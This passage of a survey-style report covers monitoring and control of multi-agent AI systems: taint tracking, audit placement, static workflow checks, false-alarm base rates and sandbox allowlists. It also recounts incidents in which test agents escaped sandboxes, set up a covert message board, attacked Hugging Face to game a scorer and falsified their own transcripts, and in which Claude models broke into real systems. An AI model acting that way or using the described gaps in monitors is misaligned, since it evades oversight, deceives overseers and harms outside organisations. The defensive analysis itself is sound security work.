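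To reduce these errors, Dai and colleagues require trusted software around every tool to record who called it, what it acts on and which earlier step led to the call. This software holds back any high-impact action of unknown origin. It cannot help if an agent can send data by a route it does not cover, the weakness Schneider warned about in monitors generally.

Even a complete record may not show where the content of a summary came from. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this happens. An agent may rewrite confidential text so that no phrase survives, or store the text in memory and use it days later. A document may also change which tool the agent calls without any of its words appearing in the call. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) similarly concludes from several defences that the influence of untrusted text can cause harm even if the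 final message contains none of it.

SafeFlow copies a text's label to any rewritten version, whatever the new version says. This works as long as the graph contains the arrow, but it also labels a summary that omits everything sensitive. Cai and colleagues' tool, NeuroTaint, instead looks for evidence that the source affected the action. It adds a unique code to incoming text and checks whether the code reappears, then compares the wording and meaning of the source with those of the later tool call. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call had the source been neutral.

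Schneider's monitors cannot determine the answer to that last question, and the language model can only estimate it. NeuroTaint still found 37 of the 40 cases in which this estimate was the main evidence.

Cai and colleagues wrote 400 test scenarios, half of which involved a real flow from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. NeuroTaint missed 13 of the 200 real flows and wrongly reported flows in 16 of the other 200 scenarios. It missed ten of the real flows because their meaning faded through repeated paraphrasing or delayed retrieval from memory. FIDES, an earlier system that in this test mostly treated any path from source to tool as a flow, missed 92 real flows and wrongly reported flows in 106 scenarios.

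The comparison may be unfair to FIDES, which raised no alerts in four of the 20 agent frameworks. Those four account for 40 of its misses, and the lack of alerts could reflect a problem in connecting FIDES to them. But relying on paths alone also led FIDES to make 106 false reports. NeuroTaint examines the record only after a run, so it can explain a leak but not stop it.

### When an action cannot wait

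SafeFlow can block the email in its example because the email has not been sent yet. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to everything an agent changes. In its example, an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises the log and prepares a Slack message. Cordon makes changes to local files in a temporary copy and puts the message in an outbox. When the task is ready, it checks how the message, the files and the log are connected, then either applies the changes and sends the message or discards both.

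Cordon stopped the harmful action in all 45 of its risky test workflows. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. The team that built Cordon also wrote the workflows. Because all 45 were risky, the test could not measure a false positive rate. On two benchmarks of harmless tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

The outbox works for a final step, such as the message to Hannah, but not for an action whose result the agents need before they can continue. If the notification agent had to book an interview room before writing an invitation, holding back the booking would stop the task.

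A company can identify many of these actions before the run because they depend on the tools. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions into those that change nothing, those that another action can reverse and those that are impractical or impossible to reverse. *MemTX* (2026) describes a check that applies only to irreversible actions. For example, it blocks a refund until the agent has settled whether the customer is eligible. *Parallax* (2026) recommends that a person approve actions outside the system's control, such as sending email.

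If a harmful action has already happened, the remaining option is compensation, a second action that offsets the first. According to *POLAR* (2026), the SagaLLM system prepares compensating actions when it builds a workflow and runs them in reverse order if a step fails. This could cancel a room booking, but if the notification agent had sent CVs to a stranger, asking the stranger to delete them would not make them private again.

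### Choosing which steps to inspect

SafeFlow checks every workflow. If the auditor is a language model, each inspection costs money, so a company may be able to afford only some of them. Inspecting only at the end is cheap, but the auditor then has to read a long record, and a mistake may have already spread through most of the work.

*BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to allocate a limited number of inspections. The method builds a graph whose nodes are messages, tool results and other outputs, with an arrow wherever one depends on another. A node that the auditor approves becomes a trusted point for that round. The next inspection covers everything since the last trusted point on each branch, so the auditor can catch a bad message without inspecting the agent that wrote it.

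The placement rule uses two quantities:

$$w(u) = \text{gap}(u) \times \big(1 + |\text{Desc}(u)|\big), \qquad J(S) = \sum_{v}\ \sum_{u \in \text{Ctx}(v \mid S)} w(u).$$

The weight $w(u)$ of a node $u$ increases with $\text{gap}(u)$, the number of rounds since the agent that produced it was last audited, and with the size of $\text{Desc}(u)$, the set of later nodes that depend on $u$. $S$ is the set of inspection points, and $\text{Ctx}(v \mid S)$ contains $v$ and everything that leads to it, back to the nearest inspection point on each branch. $J(S)$ is therefore the total unchecked exposure, and it counts a node again for every later node that inherits its output without a check.

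BRA-Audit adds one point at a time, always choosing the one that reduces $J$ the most, because finding the best set of points could require comparing a huge number of combinations. It makes these choices before each round, using the graph from the rounds so far.

### A small example

Suppose all the applications are in Portuguese, so they pass through a translation agent, and BRA-Audit inspected every agent in the previous round. Each gap is then 1. In the final round, BRA-Audit always inspects the agent that produces the result, which here is the notification agent. The budget allows one more inspection.

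| Step | Weight | Exposure up to this step | Later steps | Exposure an inspection would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database agent returns the applications | 4 | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Translation agent translates them | 3 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Orchestrator writes the summary | 2 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Notification agent prepares the message | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In a simple chain like this one, the last column is the exposure up to the step multiplied by the number of later steps. The extra inspection goes to the translation, which reduces the total exposure from 30 to 16. If the database agent had gone three rounds without inspection, its weight would be 12 instead of 4. Inspecting its output would then reduce the total exposure by 36, compared with 30 for the translation, so BRA-Audit would choose the database agent.

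If the auditor finds a problem in the translation, the system can block it from reaching the orchestrator, sanitise it by removing the suspicious sentence, isolate the translation agent, or roll back to the last trusted point and repeat the work. BRA-Audit's main procedure combines blocking with rollback, then inspects the repeated work. Repeating the work may not help if the agent reads the same poisoned letter again.

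The formula measures how far an error could spread among the agents, not how much harm an action could do outside the system. An email sent halfway through a run would get a low weight if no later steps depended on it, even if it contained every CV. It would be safer to check irreversible actions separately and use the inspection budget for the rest.

### Results with a limited budget

Wang and colleagues told 20% of the agents to mislead the others. On AgentsNet, a set of coordination tasks, the average score fell from 81.6% without an attack to 44.1% with one, and BRA-Audit restored it to 82.1%. Two methods that used more computation, PeerGuard and a debate between agents, scored 83.6% and 86.6%.

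The placement rule itself was tested against random inspection points, with both methods inspecting 40% of the candidate nodes. BRA-Audit scored 86.0% on 150 reasoning questions, compared with 82.0% for random placement. On tasks about developing research ideas, the scores were 90.2% and 82.1%. The first difference amounts to about six questions, so the research tasks provide better evidence for the rule. Leaving out the time since the last inspection reduced the AgentsNet score from 82.1% to 75.8%, and leaving out the number of later nodes reduced it to 79.3%.

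The paper does not compare its method with inspections at regular intervals under the same budget. The closest comparison is AuditAgent, which audits round by round and scored 71.4% on AgentsNet with somewhat less computation. AuditAgent also audits differently, so the difference in scores does not isolate the effect of timing.

Having BRA-Audit inspect every candidate node raised the score on the reasoning questions to 89.3% but slightly lowered the research score, to 89.7%. It also raised the false positive rate in runs without an attack, from 4.7% to 12.0% on the reasoning questions and from 6.0% to 16.0% on the research tasks. These tasks consisted of discussion and written answers, so rolling back mostly meant regenerating text. The results do not show how well BRA-Audit recovers when an agent has already changed a database or sent a message.

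The best share of stages to record also varies between systems. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied which stages of a run a company needs to record to find the step that caused a failure. On runs of Magentic-One, recording 10% of the stages worked as well as recording all of them, but a set of tool-use tasks needed broader coverage. In a third system, ignoring the output of either of two agents improved the diagnosis. The best accuracy in identifying the exact step on Magentic-One was only 39.3%. The study covered ordinary faults, but an attacker who knew which 10% of the stages the company recorded could try to keep the attack within the other 90%.

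## Coverage, false alarms and cost of the two approaches

A monitor that records only some stages of a run leaves gaps, and even one that records everything covers only the paths that runs have taken. A static check can cover every path in a workflow graph before the first run, but it can't check what the models will write. Few measurements compare the two approaches directly. The closest comparison comes from Agentproof, the checker that extracts workflow graphs from agent frameworks.

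### Three faults compared

Xavier and colleagues compare Agentproof with runtime guardrails, which are filters that inspect a model's output or tool calls as they happen.

| Fault | Agentproof | Runtime guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| An exit that no run can reach, on a rarely used branch | Finds it before deployment | Miss it unless a run takes the branch |
| Harmful text written by a model | Cannot find it | Can catch it |
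| A path around human approval | Finds the path | May miss it unless a run takes the path |

This comparison is an argument, since the team did not run any guardrails on these cases. The last row also depends on what counts as a miss. During testing, a way around approval stays hidden if no test triggers it. In live use, a monitor that blocks every email without a recorded approval would stop the first unapproved one, though the company would learn of the fault later than with a static check. The guardrails that Xavier and colleagues name mostly filter content, so they would probably need an extra rule to do this.

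Dead ends are harder for a monitor to detect. If a plan has no arrow from the step that drafts an email to the step that sends it, the run stops after drafting, and a monitor that reacts to events has nothing to detect. A time limit would reveal the problem, but only after the email was late.

In Agentproof's tests, the one measured difference was a missing review that the graph search found but that did not appear in ten random traces of the same workflow. A single case does not show how often this happens, but the chance that testing misses a branch can be calculated from how often runs take it. If a run takes the branch with probability $p$, ten independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-p)^{10}$. That is 35% for a branch taken in one run in ten, and 90% for one taken in one run in a hundred. A tester would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of covering the rarer branch.

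Agentproof's monitor also caught problems in three example workflows that had passed all the structural checks the team applied. The team gave the monitor one safe and two unsafe traces for each workflow. It let the three safe traces through and blocked, halted or escalated all six unsafe ones. The team chose the traces, so this result shows only that the monitor applies its rules correctly.

A monitor that uses a language model has a further weakness, because the attacker's text can reach that model. Dai and colleagues tested this by planting text in retrieved documents to mislead the model that gathers evidence for SafeFlow. The most effective text was a false claim that the action was authorised, which raised the attack success rate from 12.7% to 15.4%. The effect was probably small because SafeFlow's model cannot release an action by itself.

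### Paths that no run can take

A check that covers every path in the graph also covers some that cannot happen. Suppose the company's invitation workflow checks twice whether a post is senior. The first router sends invitations for senior posts to a human reviewer, and the second adds a confidential salary figure to those invitations. If the company lists the salary tool as sensitive, Agentproof's strict check for human approval will report a path that takes the junior arrow at the first router and the senior arrow at the second. The warning is false because a post does not change grade between the two steps.

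Agentproof reports this path because it treats every branch as possible. For the same reason, a clean result covers every run that stays within the graph. Xavier and colleagues have not measured how many false warnings this assumption causes, but they suggest adding the routers' conditions to the search so that it can skip impossible paths.

Whether a path is impossible depends on what chooses the route. If ordinary code looks up the grade in a database, the two routers will agree. If a language model reads the job advert at each router, it may give two different answers, and an attacker's text may push it towards one of them. A tool should therefore skip only the paths that ordinary code rules out.

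AgentFlow, the tool that traces data through source code, makes a similar assumption. In the example with a research agent and an operations agent, Wang and colleagues note that static analysis cannot determine whether the research agent will search the web or hand over to the operations agent, or whether the operations agent will send an email. AgentFlow keeps all these possibilities in its graph, so a finding means that the code permits a path, even if no run ever takes it.

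### False alarms when attacks are rare

A false static warning needs attention once for each version of the workflow, but a monitor can raise a false alarm on any run. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, used Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely an alarm is to be real when attacks on a computer system are rare:

$$P(I \mid A) = \frac{P(I)\,P(A \mid I)}{P(I)\,P(A \mid I) + P(\neg I)\,P(A \mid \neg I)}.$$

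Here $I$ means that an attack is taking place, $A$ means that the monitor raises an alarm, and $\neg$ means "not". The left side is the probability that an alarm is real. On the right, $P(I)$ is the share of runs that contain an attack, $P(A \mid I)$ is the detection rate, and $P(A \mid \neg I)$ is the false positive rate.

Suppose a company runs its agents 10,000 times and 10 of the runs contain an attack. Its monitor detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless runs.

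1. Of the 10 attacks, 9 cause an alarm.
2. Of the 9,990 harmless runs, about 500 cause an alarm.
3. Of about 509 alarms, 9 are real, or 1.8%.

The result changes greatly with the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 9 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 100 | 9 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 9 | 90% |

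Catching more attacks helps much less. If the monitor caught all ten attacks but still flagged 5% of harmless runs, only 2.0% of its alarms would be real.

In Axelsson's example, a small network produces a million log records a day, and 20 of them come from attacks. With perfect detection and a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms are real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are. He also cites research on operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggests that most people lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. He had no such experiments from computer security, but if the same is true there, even a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would be too high for the network in the example.

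Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that the base-rate fallacy still applies to anomaly detection and that people lack a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be. He also says the data-mining detectors of Axelsson's time were never practical because none got its false alarm rate below about one in a thousand.

SafeFlow's average false positive rate of 5.9% gives a similar result, about 590 false alarms in the 10,000 runs. Even if every failed attack had caused an alarm, fewer than nine alarms would be real, or about 1.5% of all alarms.

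Adding rules to a monitor can make this worse. Dai and colleagues tried SafeFlow with 14 labels instead of 7, adding labels for actions such as payments, public posts and changes to access rights. The attack success rate fell from 12.7% to 8.9%, but the false positive rate rose from 5.9% to 7.4%. In the example, the extra labels would stop about 0.4 more attacks and cause 150 more false alarms. They could still be worthwhile if one attack might empty a bank account.

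Some measures do not show this effect. Dai and colleagues also report paired success, the share of matched pairs in which the system completes the harmless task and blocks the harmful one. The 14 labels raised paired success from 79.0% to 81.3%, but this measure gives harmless and harmful tasks equal weight, while the example has 999 harmless runs for each attack.

The number of false alarms also depends on whether the false positive rate applies to each run or each step. If a monitor has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each of the six steps in the hiring plan, it will flag about 0.6% of harmless runs, or about 60 in the example instead of 10.

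Testers need about 3,000 harmless runs without a single false alarm to be 95% confident that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%. The test of COBRA, which sets limits for each branch of a plan, had 138 harmless cases, and the test of AgentGuardian's learned policies had 80.

Companies that monitor ordinary computers already have this problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements by Yang and colleagues at a security operations centre, a team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or roughly 2 to 13 a day, were true attacks. Another 27% were attempted attacks that failed. In another 49%, the rule had matched correctly, but the activity had a legitimate business reason. An alert about the weekly summary to Hannah could easily fall into this last group, since the summary sends out text based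 on private records.

Teams often respond by adding exclusions, which stop a rule from raising alerts about particular activity. *The Exclusion Ratchet* reports that these exclusions accumulate and persist. Static checks carry a similar risk because Agentproof lets developers exclude particular nodes. A developer might reasonably exclude the false warning about the salary tool. If a colleague later replaces one of the routers with a language model, the path becomes possible, but the exclusion still hides it.

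### What each check costs

Agentproof's structural checks took 0.04 milliseconds on a graph of 50 nodes and about 105 milliseconds on one of 5,000. SafeFlow added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow, although the workflows had only 3 to 10 nodes. The two sets of figures are not like for like:

- Agentproof checks a workflow once per version, while SafeFlow works during every run.
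- Agentproof's timings come from artificial graphs and cover only the structural checks, not the search for breaches of rules about order.
- SafeFlow has to wait for a language model to interpret requests and messages, which Agentproof never reads.

Dai and colleagues do not report SafeFlow's overhead on harmless runs, which would make up most of a company's bill. On average, SafeFlow added 3.9 model calls and 9.5 seconds to the harmful workflows it blocked, and 2.4 calls and 4.3 seconds to those it wrongly released. If it added about as much to harmless runs as to the wrongly released ones, 10,000 harmless runs would need 24,000 extra model calls and about 12 extra hours of waiting in total.

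Agentproof's own monitor gives a fairer comparison. It processed 1,000 events in 4.0 milliseconds, because it only has to look up the automaton's next state in a table for each event. Monitoring therefore takes little time when the rules concern simple events, and most of SafeFlow's delay probably comes from the model calls. Static analysis can also be slow. AgentFlow took a median of 14 seconds per project.

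Preparation also takes time. To check an eight-node email workflow with SPIN, a general-purpose checking program, a developer would have to describe it in about 60 lines of SPIN's own language. Xavier and colleagues say this takes hours even for small graphs. Agentproof avoids most of this work by extracting the workflow graph automatically, though someone still has to write the rules.

The largest cost of monitoring may be the reviewers' time. If each false alarm takes five minutes to investigate, the 500 in the example would take about 42 hours. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the ten false alarms would take 50 minutes.

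### Combinations with test results

Agentproof can use one rule for both methods, so developers don't have to keep two versions consistent. Before deployment, it searches the rule's automaton together with the graph. The same automaton can also follow the events of a run. If it reaches "violated", Agentproof can warn someone, block the action, halt the run or escalate the case.

Using both modes could also help when the static check warns about a path that may be impossible. Instead of redesigning the workflow, a developer could exclude the warning and let the monitor block the path if a run ever takes it. Xavier and colleagues do not report testing this, and they tested the monitor on simulated and selected traces, not on live agents.

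When the plan check and the runtime monitor use the same rule, a mistake in that rule affects both. Under the rule about reviewing drafts, the plan check approved the invitation workflow even though nobody reviewed invitations for junior posts, and the monitor would let those invitations through too.

COBRA provides stronger evidence for setting limits in advance and enforcing them during a run, because branch steering never succeeded against it. However, COBRA also loses usefulness because its plan is fixed. Its false positive rate of about 3% would cause around 290 false alarms in the 10,000-run example.

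### Plans that change during a run

Agentproof's guarantee applies only to the graph it checked. If the orchestrator can add an agent during a run, such as a translation agent, someone has to forbid such changes or check each new graph. Xavier and colleagues leave automatic rechecking to future work.

Speed should not be an obstacle, because Agentproof checks small graphs quickly. Making the framework report every change to the graph before an agent uses the new arrow is harder. Like any check of a revised plan, the search must also account for what the run has already done.

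*AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a layer of trusted software that would control how agents create sub-agents. An agent would have to request each new sub-agent from this layer, which would grant the sub-agent only rights that its parent already has. The layer would also limit the depth of delegation, and withdrawing a parent's rights would withdraw those of all its sub-agents.

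Such a request would be a natural time to recheck the graph. Limiting the sub-agent's rights would not be enough, because it could still create an unsafe route using only permitted tools. For example, it might pass applications from the database agent to the notification agent without a summary.

### Allowlists enforced by the operating system

AgentKernel would also enforce limits on each tool call from outside the agent's own software:

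1. Before the call, trusted software lists the files, network addresses and domain-name lookups that the tool may use. The list depends on the agent's rights, the tool's declared needs and the labels on the data involved.
2. The software installs the list through eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small checking programs inside the operating system.
3. The limits apply to the tool and to every program that the tool starts.
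4. If any of these programs breaks the limits, the system pauses it and takes corrective action.
5. After the call, another component compares the agent's plan with the trace. It reports missing, extra and reordered steps, as well as actions that the model claims to have taken but did not.

The third step addresses a weakness in checks on tool requests. A malicious tool can accept a harmless-looking request, then start a second program that uploads files. A check on the request alone would not detect the upload, but the operating system could block it. It has to do so before the program sends anything, because pausing the program afterwards would not get the data back.

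An allowlist of network addresses cannot distinguish a Slack message to Hannah from one to any other colleague, because both go to Slack's servers. AgentKernel also checks each request before the tool starts, so a rule about the recipient could be enforced there.

Zou and colleagues acknowledge that AgentKernel's protection fails if an agent has another route to its tools, such as a saved password, and that some decisions still rely on language models that an attacker might mislead. They also note that the eBPF part works mainly on Linux, so other operating systems would need a substitute. They have yet to measure speed and security thoroughly under realistic conditions, so there is no evidence of how much AgentKernel would slow a tool call or how many attacks it would stop.

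### Using static findings to direct a monitor

A static check could also help decide which paths to monitor most closely. A company could reserve slow inspections by a language model for the risky paths that AgentFlow reports and apply fast rules everywhere else. It would still need to monitor the other paths, because AgentFlow misses some risks. AgentFlow's results do not show how well this design would work.

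The monitor could also reveal errors in the static graph. If a trace contains a transition that the graph lacks, either an agent left the permitted paths or the extractor missed that transition. In both cases, the static result no longer covers that run. SentinelAgent already combines a graph drawn before the run with monitoring during it, but its two case studies report no detection or false positive rates to use in Axelsson's formula.

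## Incidents, production accounts and published guidance

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI that should have had no contact with each other exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts came out on August 26. OpenAI published a technical report on its systems and its response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

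### Agents that were meant to be isolated

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do. It ran each agent in its own sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate it from the other agents and the internet. All the agents could fetch software packages from a shared internal service. The agents nevertheless reached the internet and then parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

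A workflow graph of the test should have had no arrows between agents, but the agents turned the shared package service into a message board. The first message on the main board was sent on July 8, and within a few hours more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

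Many of these agents had tasks that they could not solve in the permitted way. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's tests. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents tried to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

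One agent also came to act as an orchestrator on the board. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on to others. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that traced back to it. The agents adopted signals such as HOLD and VETO to avoid interfering with each other. A static check of the test plan could not have covered this delegation, because none of it was in the plan.

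### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to notice the board before July 11, when the attack reached Hugging Face's production systems.

| Date | What people or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | Its report describes no response at the time |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
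| July 5 | An alert followed the failure of the shared service under heavy agent traffic | It took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter access, and resumed the tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken in | It asked Hugging Face the next day whether OpenAI's own data was affected |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving identities and access rights | It stopped the test runs and linked them to Hugging Face on July 20 |

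Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The June alert is the most instructive, since it was a correct alarm two weeks before the attack and the responders found the message board. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or did not grasp what it meant, a problem that a more sensitive detector would not have solved.

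Hugging Face noticed the attack without knowing who was behind it. According to Dubach, who writes on a personal site, the company cut off the agents' access on July 13. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its logs. It wanted to use AI for this work, but commercial providers' safeguards hindered the investigation because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the company instead used an open-weight model on its own computers.

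### How complete the logs were

Wijk and colleagues had two main records, a copy of the message board and a set of about 1,300 agent transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. The message board copy had about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. After reassembling the fragments, the team counted about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

Both records had gaps. Some agents also communicated through other channels, though probably not much. Most transcripts were missing some activity, but the team estimates it had slightly more than 90% of what the agents did on the board. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the team had to reconstruct the order of events.

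Some agents had also falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls recorded with a false command or output. The cases the team found were small tests, and the steps that set them up were still visible. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified transcripts unless those logs differ from the transcripts Wijk and colleagues received.

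Conformance checking replays a log against the plan, so a falsified step would pass as a real one. Schneider's condition that the system cannot tamper with its monitor therefore has to cover the log too. If an agent can change its own environment, some of the recording has to happen outside that environment.

The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens, too long for anyone to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise them. They did not catch it lying about the transcripts, but they found other errors and cannot rule out deception.

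### What OpenAI changed, and what might have helped earlier

OpenAI shut down the research model and has since tightened its network limits and moved risky code into stronger sandboxes. It is also extending the monitors that read a model's reasoning and tool calls, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under its new rules, unauthorised coordination between agents will be one trigger for escalating an alert.

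OpenAI claims that its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. It may well be right, but it made this judgement after studying the incident, and it does not report how often the monitor pages staff about ordinary runs. The rule about pausing may matter more than paging staff earlier, since they already had an alarm in June.

Neither report tests which earlier check would have stopped the board from forming, so the following points are inference:

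- **Before the run:** A reviewer could have listed every service that more than one agent can write to. Each such service is a possible arrow between agents, even if the plan contains none. A reviewer could also have removed or marked the tasks that no model had ever solved, although some of them might only be very hard.
- **During the run:** Because the agents were supposed to be isolated, a single message from one to another broke the plan. A fixed rule could have flagged it without a statistical baseline, provided the monitor could tell a message from a request for a package.

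Software that learns a baseline from past runs, as AgentGuardian does from a trial period, might have made things worse. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, so a baseline learned from the May and June logs could have included the message board as normal behavior.

### When the plan and the environment disagree

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations.

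All six runs used environments from an outside partner, Irregular. Claude's task was to find hidden information on a simulated network, and it was told in its instructions that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Both companies assumed that a barrier was in place, but none existed, so nothing had to be bypassed.

| Case | Model | What happened | After signs that the target was real |
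|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (four runs) | Claude Opus 4.7 | It broke into a company that shared a name with the fictional target and reached several hundred rows of production data | It continued |
| 2 (one run) | Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran | It persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation |
| 3 (one run) | An internal test model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped |

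Anthropic draws only limited conclusions from the last column because the three models faced different situations. It reports no coordination between agents, so these cases concern whether a plan describes its environment accurately.

A reviewer who read only the plan would have approved these tests, because the plan said "no internet" and every planned action was acceptable on a closed network. Anthropic writes that carefully validating every internet path before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. It also thinks Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had specified which systems were in scope.

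The first of these checks can be very simple. Before the run, ordinary software inside the test environment could try to reach outside addresses, and the test would start only if every attempt failed. During the run, the first successful outside connection would be a clear warning. These two examples are inferences, as Anthropic does not describe how it would carry out the checks. The hiring company could run a similar check by using the notification agent's credentials to try to send a test message to someone other than Hannah.

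The earliest incident took place in April, and Anthropic found the incidents in late July, within two days of starting its review. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed anything. The evidence was in the transcripts all along, but nobody had looked at it closely enough.

### A security system run by five agents

Accounts of deployed systems are rarer than test results, and they usually come from the people who built them. InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* describes agents that help protect the core of a large telecom operator's 5G network. CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI*, by Willem Berroubache of Orange Innovation, seems to describe the same platform. The InfoQ article calls it a "current production pattern", but Berroubache wrote in June 2026 that it was still being developed and rolled out.

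| Agent | Job |
|---|---|
| Triage | Sorts security events and picks out new patterns |
| Context | Fetches information about the network for the others |
| Detection engineering | Writes rules to detect new threats |
| Response | Proposes ways to contain a threat |
| Reviewer | Approves, rejects or escalates every proposal |

The agents send each other tasks through A2A, an open protocol for messages between agents. They reach databases and other tools through MCP, an open protocol for connecting models to tools. Each agent has its own identity, which the tool servers check before releasing any data. According to CNCF's article, network rules also limit which agents can reach which tool server. These controls use software to enforce a permission table like the one in the hiring example.

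The reviewer does not use a language model to judge whether an action is safe. It passes the details to a policy written in code, which returns one of three answers: carry out the action, reject it, or send it to a person. The published example works like this when the response agent wants to isolate part of the network:

1. If the component is on a list of sensitive ones, a person decides.
2. If a mistake could affect more than 0.2% of customer traffic, the policy rejects the action. (Elsewhere, the article has a person decide such cases.)
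3. If the action is reversible and the agent's confidence is at least 0.9, the policy allows it.
4. In every other case, a person decides.

The last line is a safer default than SEAgent's, which allows any action that no rule matches. A second program then checks every change to the computing cluster, whatever the reviewer decided. For example, it rejects software from outside the company's registry.

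The weak point is that the agent proposing an action also estimates the traffic at risk and its own confidence. If an attacker's text misled that agent, it could report 0.1% of traffic at risk and 0.95 confidence, and the policy would correctly apply its rules to false figures. The designers recognised this danger for configuration changes, which only the reviewer may mark as validated. They could likewise take the traffic estimate away from the proposing agent by having ordinary software calculate it from a map of the network.

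To limit cost, a conventional anomaly detector scores each event first and passes only unusual ones to the language models. An attack that resembles normal traffic would therefore never reach the agents. Staff can also tighten the threshold when the system is busy, so an attacker might be able to flood it with odd events and hide the attack among those that are no longer passed on. The article does not discuss this risk.

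For monitoring, the platform gives every task a trace number that follows it through all the agents and tools. Berroubache writes that this let his team reconstruct one automated decision in about 15 minutes, which would otherwise have taken a day. The platform also records how often the reviewer allows, rejects and escalates proposals. A sudden rise in the rate of allowed proposals could be an early sign that something is wrong with the estimates.

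### Performance figures and security evidence

InfoQ's article reports that incident detection and response times both fell by about 40%. The agents wrote more than 80 detection rules, and the human work for each new rule fell from about three hours to 15 minutes. These figures come from the operator's internal benchmark and incident records, with its previous system as the baseline.

They show how well the agents do their job when nobody attacks the agents themselves. The article gives no attack success rate for the agents and no false positive rate for the reviewer. The 0.5% limit on false positives in one sample message is a target for a detection rule, not a measured result. The author warns readers to assume that any untested safety constraint is insufficient.

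The article is more useful as a record of what was hard to build. The policy took little code but several rounds of discussion with the security team, mostly about how much traffic an action may put at risk. The author would now split the reviewer into two parts, one that checks an action against the policy beforehand and one that checks afterwards whether it had the expected effect. Nobody has published a test of the split version.

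### What the guidance recommends

Much of the telecom design matches published advice. AWS's guidance is the most detailed. Its starting point, set out in *Design principles*, is that each agent should have its own identity and the fewest privileges its job allows, and that agents should treat messages from other agents as untrusted. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, has a top ten for agentic applications, but it names dangers without giving instructions. The table pairs AWS's advice with the closest OWASP categories.

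| Subject | AWS's advice | OWASP category |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and privileges | Give each agent a cryptographic identity instead of a shared key, and limit its credentials to the session | ASI03: Identity and Privilege Abuse |
| Messages | Sign messages, and verify the signature before acting | ASI07: Insecure Inter-Agent Communication |
| Repeated failures | Limit retries, stop the failing step and set the run aside for investigation | ASI08: Cascading Failures |
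| Logs and monitoring | Record every step, and raise an alert when agents communicate along new paths | ASI10: Rogue Agents |

The vendor PointGuard AI claims on its page *Secure agent-to-agent communication* to address all four of these categories. This shows how companies use the list, but the claim is not a test result.

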